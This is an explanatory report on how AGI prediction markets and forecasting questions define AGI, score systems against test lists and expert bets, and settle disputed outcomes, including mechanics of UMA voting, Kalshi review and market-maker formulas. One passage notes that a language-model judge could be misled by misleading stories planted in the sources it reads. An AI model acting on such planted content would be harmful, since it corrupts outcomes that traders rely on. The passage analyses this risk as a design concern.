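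On 21 September Astra also won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. Kenny (2026) says in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that Astra wrote all the software connecting it to the game and that he didn't read the code. But Astra was allowed to consult references during the attempt, including the game's source code. Metaculus's rule doesn't specify whether a system can consult a walkthrough of Montezuma's Revenge, or whether having read one in training would disqualify it.

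These results make it likely that Astra or a similar model could explore the 24 rooms. But nobody seems to have published an attempt under the stated limits. There isn't much reason to try, since a company would gain little publicity from completing a game from 1984, and the people who care most about the result are forecasters on Metaculus.

A related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, allows only 30 minutes of learning. In a December 2024 copy of the question, the median forecast was July 2025. By November 2025 the question was still open and Metaculus gave April 2026. Forecasters may have overestimated how fast AI would learn the game, underestimated how long it would take for anybody to try, or both.

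The requirement for a unified system is also open to dispute. In March 2025, on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader bought No because of this requirement and the Atari game. A single model that can read, write, see and play games now seems to meet the requirement reasonably well. But a model plays a game through a harness, the surrounding software that feeds it information and carries out its moves, and it is unclear how much of the work the harness is allowed to do.

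The harness can change the score a great deal. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. With a standard harness that let it carry forward notes, it scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If a checklist required 90% on this benchmark without specifying the harness, whether Astra passed would depend on which one was used.

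### Where the harder list stands

The two written exams on the harder list are probably within reach of current models, but the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI reported an average above 90% on MMLU for its model o1 in 2024. To pass, a system needs 75% in every subject as well as the required average, and developers usually publish only the average. MMLU's answer key also has mistakes, notoriously in virology, so a model could fall below 75% in a subject because it gave the right answers.

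As with Winogrande, developers have moved away from APPS and now report scores on newer programming tests. A model that can write the software for its own NetHack attempt should solve interview questions easily, but that does not establish that it would score 90% under APPS's strict marking, which requires a program to pass every test case.

The other two criteria are more likely to delay the question's resolution. No system seems to have publicly passed a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The median forecast for a separate question about a long test of this sort, listed in Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), has been as late as May 2029. One pass would be enough if Metaculus's administrators thought the test was well designed, so a developer could keep trying until a system passed by luck.

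There is also no well-known case of a general AI system building the model Ferrari. A robotics company could show similar skill by assembling something more useful, such as a gearbox, and Metaculus accepts "a sufficiently similar demonstration". Someone would have to decide whether a gearbox is similar enough, and whether the system controlling the robot is the same one that passed the written exams.

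People who bet on benchmarks have known for some time that a test can fall out of use. On Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of two people who had bet on slow progress wrote that they would very likely lose, unless "people stop publishing on all the benchmarks that we used". He considered this a strange way to avoid losing, but it is now fairly normal for developers to stop publishing scores on a benchmark when their models get close to full marks. A question that depends on a published score can therefore stay open because AI has become too good at the test.

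### Why a forecast can include dates in the past

Metaculus deals with slow testing by backdating the answer. Both questions resolve to the date a public report first described the system and its capabilities, even if people only judge later that it meets the criteria. If Astra passed the four easier tests in March 2027, the resolution date could be 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released the model.

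It can therefore be rational to put probability on a date that has already passed. If a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that Astra could pass the easier list, and a 50% chance that somebody will demonstrate this if it can, she should put 30% on 3 September 2026, the day Astra was released. In the October forecast for the easier question, forecasters as a group put 25% on dates up to 23 September. If Metaculus would date a system from its launch, this means they thought the chance that Astra or an earlier system would turn out to qualify was a little under 25%.

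A reader has good reason to ignore the forecast's probability on past dates only if they believe that nobody has passed the tests yet and that no existing system will later turn out to qualify.

The dating rule is also ambiguous, because the public report has to describe the system "and its capabilities". OpenAI's launch materials for Astra described its skill with computers and software, but if the first account of it playing Montezuma's Revenge appeared in March 2027, Metaculus could reasonably choose that date instead of the launch date. The choice would decide some bets on whether AGI arrives by a given date. A bet on arrival before 2028 would also be hard to settle as No on 1 January 2028, because someone might show in 2029 that a system from 2027 had qualified.

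Backdating is still better than using the date of the test, which would make the forecast depend heavily on when a hobbyist had time to run it. But backdating means nobody can be sure when the question is over.

### Scoring a system against an educated adult

A newer list, in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), is much broader than either of Metaculus's. The paper, whose 33 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

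The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the paper adapts these into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". A system that scores 100% is AGI. Physical skills don't count toward the score.

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
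| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zeros for memory storage reflect a real difference from people. A new employee remembers on Thursday what her manager corrected on Monday, but GPT-5 had no lasting way to learn from a conversation. The retrieval tests cover how a system uses knowledge it already has, and systems lose points on them for inventing facts.

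The list is a large collection of tasks that anyone can assess by hand, using the best tests available at the time, rather than a data set that can be run automatically. This keeps it from going out of date when a single benchmark does, but scoring a new model takes work and judgement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its scores from the original table, although several generations of stronger models had come out by then. Papers also differ slightly on the original total for GPT-5, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives as 58% instead of 57%.

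Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed would get nine points towards AGI, even if it couldn't retain anything it learned. This is a good objection to treating the total as a measure of progress, but a weaker one to the definition itself, because a system with no long-term storage can't reach 100%. The objection would matter a lot if a question had a pass mark of 90%, since a system with perfect scores elsewhere could then pass with no memory storage at all. Using a geometric mean would help. It multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so a zero in any domain makes the total zero, as it would for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

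*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades several definitions of AGI, credits this one for fixing its domains in advance, so that nobody can drop inconvenient ones after seeing how a system performs. But the paper notes that the definition covers many kinds of ability without requiring a system to transfer them to new conditions, and that it doesn't say whether performing when prompted is enough. A model that answers every question well but acts only when asked might count as AGI.

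The requirement for 100% is also very strict, because the list includes abilities such as keeping a musical beat and moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. A system could run a large company for a year and still fall short because it was poor at keeping a beat.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Marcus has also written lists of his own. He and the technology entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa challenged Elon Musk to a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). For Musk to win, AI would have to meet three of five benchmarks.

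In December 2024 he agreed a different bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately without spoilers.
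2. Read new mainstream novels and answer questions about plot, character and motivation.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without making things up.
4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
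7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At these odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. The real stakes are smaller, because both men promised to donate their own amount whatever happens, so the loser only gives up the choice of charity. They also asked readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

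The same forecasting page put 96% on AI meeting at least three of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030. That deadline is two years later than the bet's, but most of the difference probably comes from the pass mark. The last four tasks in the bet are meant to be hard even for the most talented people alive. Even if AI can do the other six, Brundage needs two of these four to win. If AI manages the proofs, he still needs a great book, screenplay or discovery.

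Litt, the mathematician who later conceded his own bet, raised concerns about the proof task, and the two men made it easier. The proofs should now rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of formal mathematics or close to what those libraries contain. A system passes if it converts all 20 papers, which come from different areas.

Neither man seems to have conceded or published a running score, and the deadline is more than a year away. Brundage's position looks much better than it did in January 2025. ARC Prize reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. This is good evidence for the video game task because the games were unfamiliar. Portal and NetHack are weaker evidence, since people have been writing guides to both for years. Recent AI results in mathematics make the proofs look achievable, and could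 also help Brundage win the discovery task if the judges accept mathematics as Nobel-calibre science. Books and screenplays are harder to predict, because critics who dislike machine-written novels may never agree that one deserves a Pulitzer.

Marcus and Brundage also allow for tasks that no system has attempted. Such a task counts if it is technically feasible with modest resources, which they put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Under a rule like this, the lack of an official attempt at Montezuma's Revenge would not matter. But the judges have to estimate what a system could have done. They have broad discretion and may take months, so the answer for the end of 2027 might not be known until well into 2028.

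### Whether passing a list is enough

When Nvidia's chief executive said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus complained that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and pointed to his own ten tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objected that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that Marcus had already helped to write a different definition of AGI. A reader commenting on the original bet had similarly pointed out that very few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book, a standard by which almost everyone would fail a test of general intelligence.

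A system could also pass a list without being general. Once the tests are public, a developer can train for them, and doing well on four tests does not guarantee ability at a fifth. Manifold's market on whether the harder Metaculus list is too weak suggests asking instead whether a system has any fundamental limitation that would stop it from running a company or developing new medicines. This is closer to what most people want to know about AGI, but it would be a poor basis for a bet between people who disagree about AI, because each could find a limitation, or explain one away, whenever it suited them.

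The best argument for a fixed list is that people can agree in advance on what would count as evidence, and can later tell who was right. Marcus and Brundage have very different expectations about AI, but they agreed in writing, three years ahead, that success on eight of these ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Litt could also see that he had lost his bet, because its terms were specific. If he had bet that AI would never "really understand" mathematics, he could have defended the bet indefinitely.

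Fixed lists still require judgement. Marcus and Brundage need a panel, Metaculus may need one, and somebody has to score each ability on the Hendrycks list by hand. But it is easier to settle whether a film summary contains a mistake than whether the AI that wrote it is generally intelligent, and opponents are more likely to accept the result.

How strongly a pass suggests AGI depends on the list. Full marks on the Hendrycks list would be strong evidence of human-level ability at most mental work, even if some people wanted more. A pass on Metaculus's easier list would now be weak evidence, because models may already be able to do everything on it, yet many of their daily users still don't think AGI has arrived.

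## Questions settled by judges, and how disputes are ruled on

Someone who doesn't trust a company's word or a fixed list of tests can ask a judge to decide whether a system is AGI. Traders then need to know who the judge is, how the judge defines AGI, and what happens if people object to the ruling. In one long-running series of markets on Manifold, these details changed while people were betting.

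### Manifold's yearly series

Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* belongs to a series of markets with deadlines up to 2048. They all describe AGI as a system that can reason, plan, think abstractly, "learn quickly, and learn from experience", and in theory do any intellectual task a person can. The description contains no tests and doesn't specify whether the system has to match an average person or the best one.

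In an early comment on the market for AGI before 2027, the creator of the series told Manifold users that they hadn't yet found a list of criteria that fitted, and promised to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means. This could have worked if the creator had stayed to say what the consensus was, but around March 2025 a moderator told traders that the creator had deleted their account.

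The moderators wanted the series to follow another market, so that traders would have somebody to ask about the rules. One candidate was the market behind the countdown clock on Manifold's AI page. That market depends on a demanding Turing test. In the test's strictest version, the judges are experts in AI, the human contestants have PhDs in science or engineering, and each interview lasts at least two hours. The other candidate used former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could hire instead of a person who works from home.

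Many traders disliked the Turing test. One argued that expert judges would fill the interview with trick questions to catch language models, and that many of the human contestants would fail too. Another pointed out that the big AI companies train their models not to deceive people, so the first AGI might fail for a year or two because it wouldn't pretend to be human. The moderator thought everyone at least agreed that a system had to pass such a test to count as AGI, but one trader disagreed.

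Critics also objected to the remote worker criterion, mainly because it seemed too easy to meet. A coding agent might replace a programmer on one project without being able to learn quickly or from experience, and the description requires both. Someone else suggested measuring the share of remote jobs that AI could do, but somebody would have to estimate that share. A count of the jobs AI has actually taken over would depend instead on how fast companies adopt the technology.

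On 2 November 2025 the moderators chose the market based on the remote worker. If that market resolves No, this one automatically does too, but a Yes there only starts a review by the moderators, so two sets of judges have to agree before this one resolves Yes. One trader had already guessed that the moderators would be more conservative than the creator, and suggested this as a reason the price had fallen.

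### The remote-worker test

The series now follows the Manifold market *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* Its creator's working definition of AGI is that anyone hiring a remote worker would prefer an AI to a person. Legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for wanting a person don't count, and neither does the need for someone to be there in person. The AI also has to make business sense, so one that is slower than a person and costs more than one at market wages doesn't qualify.

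Suppose an insurance company is hiring someone to handle claims from home. An AI might process routine claims faster than any applicant, at a tenth of the cost. But if a manager had to re-explain the company's exceptions to it every morning, the company might still prefer a person. The AI would then fail the test for this job, however well it did on insurance law exams.

The AGI doesn't have to be available to the public, but if an AI company claims to have one, the question's creator "won't just believe Sam Altman or whoever" and intends to err towards disbelief. A model that could do remote work in principle doesn't count until someone has turned it into a usable worker. Marcus and Brundage chose the opposite rule for their bet, where a task can count even if no system has attempted it.

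The definition of AGI was unfinished, and the description told people not to trade until the creator had fleshed out the rules, though about 40 had traded anyway. In April 2025 the creator praised a Google DeepMind paper that grades AI systems by performance, but left open whether AGI should mean "competent", "expert" or "virtuoso". In that paper, these levels mean performing at least as well as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A system that did most remote work better than the typical professional but worse than the top tenth would count as AGI if the threshold were "competent", but not if it were "expert".

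The person making this choice was also the moderator who had collected the traders' views on the series, and was betting heavily against AGI in the next few years. The moderator was open about this, and promised to explain any ruling and to let somebody else make the final decision if necessary. One trader still sold a small holding, saying people shouldn't bet on judgement calls. The moderator replied that traders' trust in a market's creator matters more than whether the creator has a bet. That is reasonable, especially with play money, but it is still awkward for someone with a large bet on No to decide how strict the definition should be.

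None of the expired markets in the series can have resolved Yes, unless the moderators contradicted themselves. The markets share a definition of AGI, so AGI before 2026 would also count as AGI before 2027, which traders in 2026 still thought very unlikely. The rulings so far were probably easy, since the market for AGI before 2026 stood at 1.1% two months before its deadline. The next market, which expires at the end of 2026, will be harder to judge because the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia have both said that AGI is here.

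### When experts say AGI already exists

On 2 February 2026, Nature published an article called *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. A trader posted it on Manifold's market for AGI before 2027 as an argument for Yes.

An account called CalibratedGhosts, which described itself as three autonomous copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, argued the other side, posting that "We are not AGI." The agents said they had found mispriced weather markets and coordinated their trades without a central controller, but had to reconstruct what they were doing from notes each time they ran out of working memory. They considered the lack of lasting learning a bigger obstacle than language ability, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was too aggressive a forecast. An AI's account of its own limits isn't proof of them, but anyone can test whether a model retains what it learned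 the day before.

Traders had made similar arguments about o3, an earlier OpenAI model. One thought o3 would write a better essay than a 16-year-old or beat one in a mathematics contest, but the teenager would finish a Pokémon game much faster. This trader took AGI to mean at least human level at everything, but wasn't sure whether that meant the level of an average human or the best.

The Nature article could have been strong evidence under the creator's original promise to follow the consensus, particularly if other researchers had agreed with it. It matters less under the remote-worker test, because a model might be intelligent by all the article's standards and an employer might still have good reasons to hire a person. Someone who buys Yes because of the article is betting that the moderators will return to a broader definition during their review.

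The moderators can't easily rely on expert opinion either. After the claims of September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with the many tests researchers have proposed, and found that none is generally accepted. Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A judge who cares about remote work would probably give more weight to the last two.

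The society also raised the question of which system is being judged. Days after the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. A judge deciding whether Astra is AGI shouldn't credit it with the discovery, but one deciding whether anybody has created AGI, as in the Manifold series, might need to consider the internal model, about which outsiders know far less.

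### Panels of experts

On the easier Metaculus question, a panel of the question's author and two AI experts votes on disagreements. The author chooses both experts, and the only condition is that he does so "in good faith". His vote decides the outcome unless both experts vote against him.

The panel may have more power on the harder question. Under the rules Manifold reproduces, that question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or a vote of the panel, "whichever comes first". Read literally, the rules allow two of the three members to declare that a system meets the criteria even if nobody has built the model Ferrari or run the two-hour Turing test. Panel members would probably be reluctant to do this, but it could settle a question that had stayed open only because nobody bothered to run the tests.

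Rules that mention experts without naming any are much weaker. The creator of a Manifold market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 planned to resolve it Yes if he thought a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. A trader compared this to asking car salesmen how good the car is. The creator admitted that the expert majority was a vague measure. He expected weak AGI to arrive but was betting No because he doubted that the experts would recognise it.

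OpenAI and Microsoft once had an arrangement, announced in October 2025, that required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explained that this took the decision out of the sole control of OpenAI's board. The board had an obvious conflict of interest, because a declaration could have been worth a lot of money to OpenAI.

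OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

Microsoft didn't say in its announcement who would choose the experts or what definition they would use. The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a premature declaration but couldn't rule that OpenAI had built AGI if OpenAI chose not to declare it.

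The panel almost certainly no longer exists. In February 2026 the two companies said their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. But in April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, took this phrase to mean that AGI no longer affected the contract. OpenAI's post doesn't mention the panel, but Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that the panel had been scrapped, along with any formal obligation for OpenAI to announce AGI. OpenAI's president made his remark about Astra four months later, apparently after the panel had ceased to exist.

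### How the exchanges handle disputes

Polymarket leaves contested outcomes to UMA, the outside system that arbitrates its markets. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a thesis from Yale, describes the procedure:

1. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, which is money they can lose if the proposal is wrong.
2. Other people have a fixed period to challenge it, between two hours and two days. If nobody does, the proposal stands.
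3. If somebody challenges it, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote. They submit sealed votes and reveal them later, which makes it harder to copy other voters.
4. The vote takes 48 to 96 hours, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

People challenge only about 1.5% of proposals, so most contracts never reach a vote. A disputed claim about AGI would very likely go to a vote, because anyone holding the losing side would have a reason to object.

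The penalty is supposed to make people vote honestly, but it rewards voting with the majority. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people try to pick the contestant they expect others to pick. On an easy question, the truth is the obvious answer to agree on. If somebody buys many tokens to force through a false result, others can profit by voting for the true one and taking the attacker's tokens. Token holders also want people to keep trusting the system, since their tokens would lose value if exchanges stopped using it.

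These incentives work less well if nobody is sure of the right answer. A token holder might believe that "I think we're there" was an announcement of AGI, but if she thought most others would vote No, she would expect to lose tokens by voting Yes. Voters would probably look for something they could all see, such as the wording in major newspapers. The vote would then measure how the press described OpenAI's claim, even though the main source in Polymarket's rules is OpenAI itself.

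The system has also failed outright at least once, according to Astral Codex Ten. In February 2025, voters decided that an apparent minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine didn't count as a full agreement. In March, a group holding Yes contracts tried again when Polymarket's employees were out of the office and few people would be voting, and pushed the vote towards Yes. The same tactic could work on an AGI contract, because a remark that voters rejected in September could be put to another vote in December.

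Kalshi makes its decisions in-house. Kota explains that its staff check the outcome against sources named in advance, and an Outcome Review Committee considers ambiguous cases. This is simpler than UMA's procedure, and because Kalshi is a regulated exchange, it is clear who is responsible for a bad decision. However, traders have to trust one company and don't get a vote. On an AGI contract, a few employees would decide what counts as an announcement.

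On Manifold, the person who creates a market normally settles it, and moderators step in if the creator disappears. This has happened to more than one AGI market. The creator of a market on whether OpenAI would hint at or claim AGI deleted their account, and a trader then asked how to reach whoever would arbitrate. The trader had been confident that the creator cared about actual AGI, but had no idea how literally a replacement would read the rules.

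Manifold can also cancel a market, which reverses everyone's trades. Traders on the AGI series objected that they could lose profits they had made years earlier, and the moderators agreed that they should avoid cancelling.

### A suit and an election

Two disputes on Polymarket show what can happen when everybody has seen the same events and still disagrees about the answer.

The first concerned whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit. Ukraine's president had vowed not to wear one until the war was over, and traders bet on whether he would. Astral Codex Ten puts the total at more than $100 million, while *When prediction markets fail*, a post by the cryptocurrency investor a16z crypto, says more than $200 million. At the Pope's funeral in 2025, Zelensky wore a smart jacket that most news organisations declined to call a suit, and UMA's voters ruled that it wasn't one. Later, at a NATO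 summit, he wore an outfit that the BBC, the New York Post and others did call a suit. The market first resolved Yes, but UMA's token holders disputed this, and after several reversals the final answer was No.

Better photographs wouldn't have settled the dispute, because it was about what counts as a suit. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition but that most people wouldn't think of it as a suit. The voters also had two conflicting standards to follow. Their earlier rulings pointed to No, but the rules required them to respect the media consensus, which had moved towards Yes.

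The same could happen with AGI. Newspapers may begin to use the term routinely for systems much like those they were cautious about in 2026, without any single event to justify the change. If UMA's voters had already ruled that a similar system or statement didn't count, a trader with a new Yes contract would have to argue against that precedent, which could make a Yes harder to get even on a somewhat stronger claim.

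The second dispute was about Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, on which people had bet more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The market's rules referred to both "official information", which favoured Maduro, and a "consensus of credible reporting", which favoured the opposition, so the people voting on the dispute had to choose between them. a16z crypto quotes complaints that the process was "severely rigged" and that traders had "their money stolen".

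Polymarket's contract on OpenAI and AGI uses the same two kinds of evidence. They would conflict if most newspapers reported that OpenAI had announced AGI, but the company issued a correction saying that its president had only given a personal opinion. The case for resolving the contract to "No" would be stronger because official information is the main source, but the rules include no procedure for settling such a conflict.

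Relying on a single source avoids this conflict but can make the result depend on when that source publishes. In November 2025, a contract on the end of the American government shutdown depended on a notice on a government website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Kalshi's AGI contract relies only on OpenAI. If an executive announced AGI in a speech on the evening of 31 December and the company published its statement the next morning, Kalshi would have to decide whether the speech or the statement counted.

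Credit default swaps have had similar problems for years. They pay out if a borrower defaults, and committees of major market participants vote on whether that has happened. a16z crypto notes that critics accuse these committees of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions, much as traders accuse UMA's voters. Professional judges working from detailed contracts still have trouble with borderline defaults, even though "default" is much clearer than "AGI".

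### AI systems as judges

a16z crypto proposes using a language model as the judge. The contract's creator would choose the exact model and prompt in advance and record both on a blockchain, where traders could inspect them before betting. The model would have no bets of its own and nobody could bribe it. It might make mistakes, but traders could study its habits and allow for them.

Using an AI model to judge an AGI contract would be awkward. The contract may run for years, so by the time it needs a ruling, the chosen model could be badly out of date or its developer might have withdrawn it. People could also plant misleading stories in the sources the model reads. If OpenAI had made the model, the model would be ruling on a claim by its own developer.

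An AI manages Manifold's market *ai singularity props*, which covers events connected with rapid AI progress. The AI searches the web, rewrites ambiguous rules and settles individual bets, and users who make requests in bad faith can be blocked for a week. One user asked it to clarify what counts as announcing AGI. Traders can get an answer before a dispute starts, but the AI may also change the rules after they have bet.

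Kota tested how well AI judges agree with human ones. He gave three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, 1,189 questions that Kalshi had settled, all from markets that closed after the start of May 2025. For each question, the models received the same sources, up to ten of them, published no later than one day after the resolution date. Each model answered Yes or No and gave a confidence level.

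Each model matched Kalshi's answer on 81% to 82% of the questions. A majority vote raised this to 82.9%, and giving more weight to confident votes raised it to 83.4%. Answering No every time would have scored 59%. Voting helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Kota calculates that a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if the models' errors had been independent.

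He also ran a version in which the models read each other's reasoning and could change their answers. It scored only 76.1%, and Kota concludes that confident models talked others out of correct answers. His own counts don't support this as the main explanation, because the models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two out of more than 3,500. Their first answers must already have been much worse than in the other version, possibly because the prompts differed. The experiment shows little benefit from debate and is only weak evidence that debate does harm.

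The more useful finding is that agreement between the models was a good guide to whether they were right:

| How the three models answered | Questions | Matched Kalshi's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed, with high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All agreed, with lower average confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

Kota suggests settling the first group, 47% of the questions, automatically and sending the rest to people. UMA's own AI tool costs about half a cent per question and can answer "Too Early" if it lacks enough evidence. That option would be important for AGI contracts, which can't settle as No before the deadline.

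The weighted vote matched Kalshi on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies, the category closest to a question about an OpenAI announcement. The test included only 50 company questions. The models were also fairly weak by late 2026 standards, so current ones would probably do better. The test measures agreement with Kalshi's staff, so a model that correctly disagreed with a bad ruling would lose a point.

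One shared mistake is particularly relevant to AGI. The models were asked whether a budget bill that became law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. All three found estimates that added up to about $825 billion but still answered No, because no source in the packet explicitly said that the bill had become law. Models that need such explicit wording would probably answer No to a hedged remark like Brockman's, and might well be right. But they could also all answer No to a real announcement if their sources described it in slightly different words from the contract's, and their agreement would make the mistake harder to notice.

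## How a market price forms and how to read a probability from it

Traders price a contract long before anyone decides how it settles. On Kalshi and Polymarket they trade with each other, and on Manifold they trade mostly against a formula that sets the price. Metaculus users submit forecasts instead of trading. To get a probability from any of these platforms, a reader needs to know which method produced the number and allow for several things that can make a price differ from what traders believe.

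### Order books on Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi and Polymarket each keep an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell. A trader can add a limit order, naming the worst price she will accept, and wait for somebody to take it. The highest price offered by a buyer is the bid, and the lowest price a seller will take is the ask. A trade happens when someone accepts one of these offers, so traders set the price rather than the exchange.

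Yes and No contracts share one order book because a Yes and a No together always pay exactly $1. If one trader offers 43 cents for Yes and another offers 57 cents for No, the exchange collects the dollar and gives each trader their contract. Early in 2026, Octagon AI listed prices of 48 cents for Yes and 57 cents for No on an OpenAI announcement before 2030. A trader could buy Yes at 48 cents but sell it for only 43, since selling Yes at 43 is the same as buying No at 57. This 5-cent gap is called the spread, and it is why the two listed prices add up to more than a dollar.

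A website that shows a single percentage for this contract might use the ask (48%), the bid (43%), the midpoint between them (45.5%) or the price of the last trade, which could be weeks old. There may be nobody willing to trade at the midpoint, even though it looks the most neutral. In an example from Polymarket, a bid of 40 cents and an ask of 60 cents give a midpoint of 50 cents. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes daily payments to traders who leave orders close to the midpoint, which should narrow the spread in the markets that qualify.

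The main alternative to an order book is an automated market maker, a program that trades with everyone according to a formula. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why the big exchanges don't use one. Somebody has to fund the program separately for every market, it can't change its formula when news breaks, and American regulators wrote their rules with order books in mind. Polymarket started with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book.

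### Market-maker formulas

A trader can't bet through an order book if no one else is interested in the question. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson addressed this problem of thin markets by proposing a market maker based on a scoring rule, a formula for grading forecasts. The market maker always quotes a price, so even a lone trader can bet.

The best-known version uses a logarithmic rule. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, express it as a cost function, which for a yes/no question is:

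C = b·ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of Yes and No shares that traders hold, and the operator chooses b. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of Yes at any moment is e^(y/b) divided by (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

Suppose b is 100, nobody holds any shares yet, and a trader buys 50 Yes shares:

1. Before the trade, C is 100·ln(2) = 69.315, and the price is 50%.
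2. After it, C is 100·ln(e^0.5 + 1) = 97.408.
3. She pays the difference, 28.09.
4. The price is now e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1), or 62.2%.

She pays about 56 cents a share on average, because the price rises as she buys. If she thinks the chance of Yes is 62.2%, she should stop there, because any more shares would cost more than she thinks they are worth. She would then expect her shares to pay out $31.12, about $3 more than she paid. Her buying moves the price to her estimate, where it stays until someone who disagrees buys No and pushes it back.

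A higher b makes the price harder to move. With b at 10 instead of 100, the same 50 shares would take the price from 50% to 99.3%. But a higher b also increases the operator's possible loss. Starting from 50%, the operator can lose at most b·ln(2), which is 69.31 when b is 100.

Manifold's *Maniswap* explains the different formula that Manifold uses for yes/no questions. The market maker holds a pool of Yes and No shares. In the simplest version, it keeps the product of the two share counts constant, and the probability of Yes is the No shares as a fraction of the whole pool. In Manifold's example, a pool with 3 Yes and 2 No shares gives a probability of 40%. A trader then spends 1 unit of currency on Yes. The market maker turns it into one share of each kind, making 4 Yes and 3 No, and gives the trader 2 Yes shares to bring the product back to 6. The pool now has 2 Yes and 3 No shares, so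 the probability is 60%.

Manifold later generalised this rule. According to Manifold's *Market details*, the market maker keeps a weighted geometric mean constant, (Yes shares)^p × (No shares)^(1−p), where p is the probability the market's creator chose at the start. When p is 50%, this is the simple version. A user's proposal, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), confirms that yes/no markets still worked this way in October 2025, and that Manifold adjusted p when someone added money to the pool.

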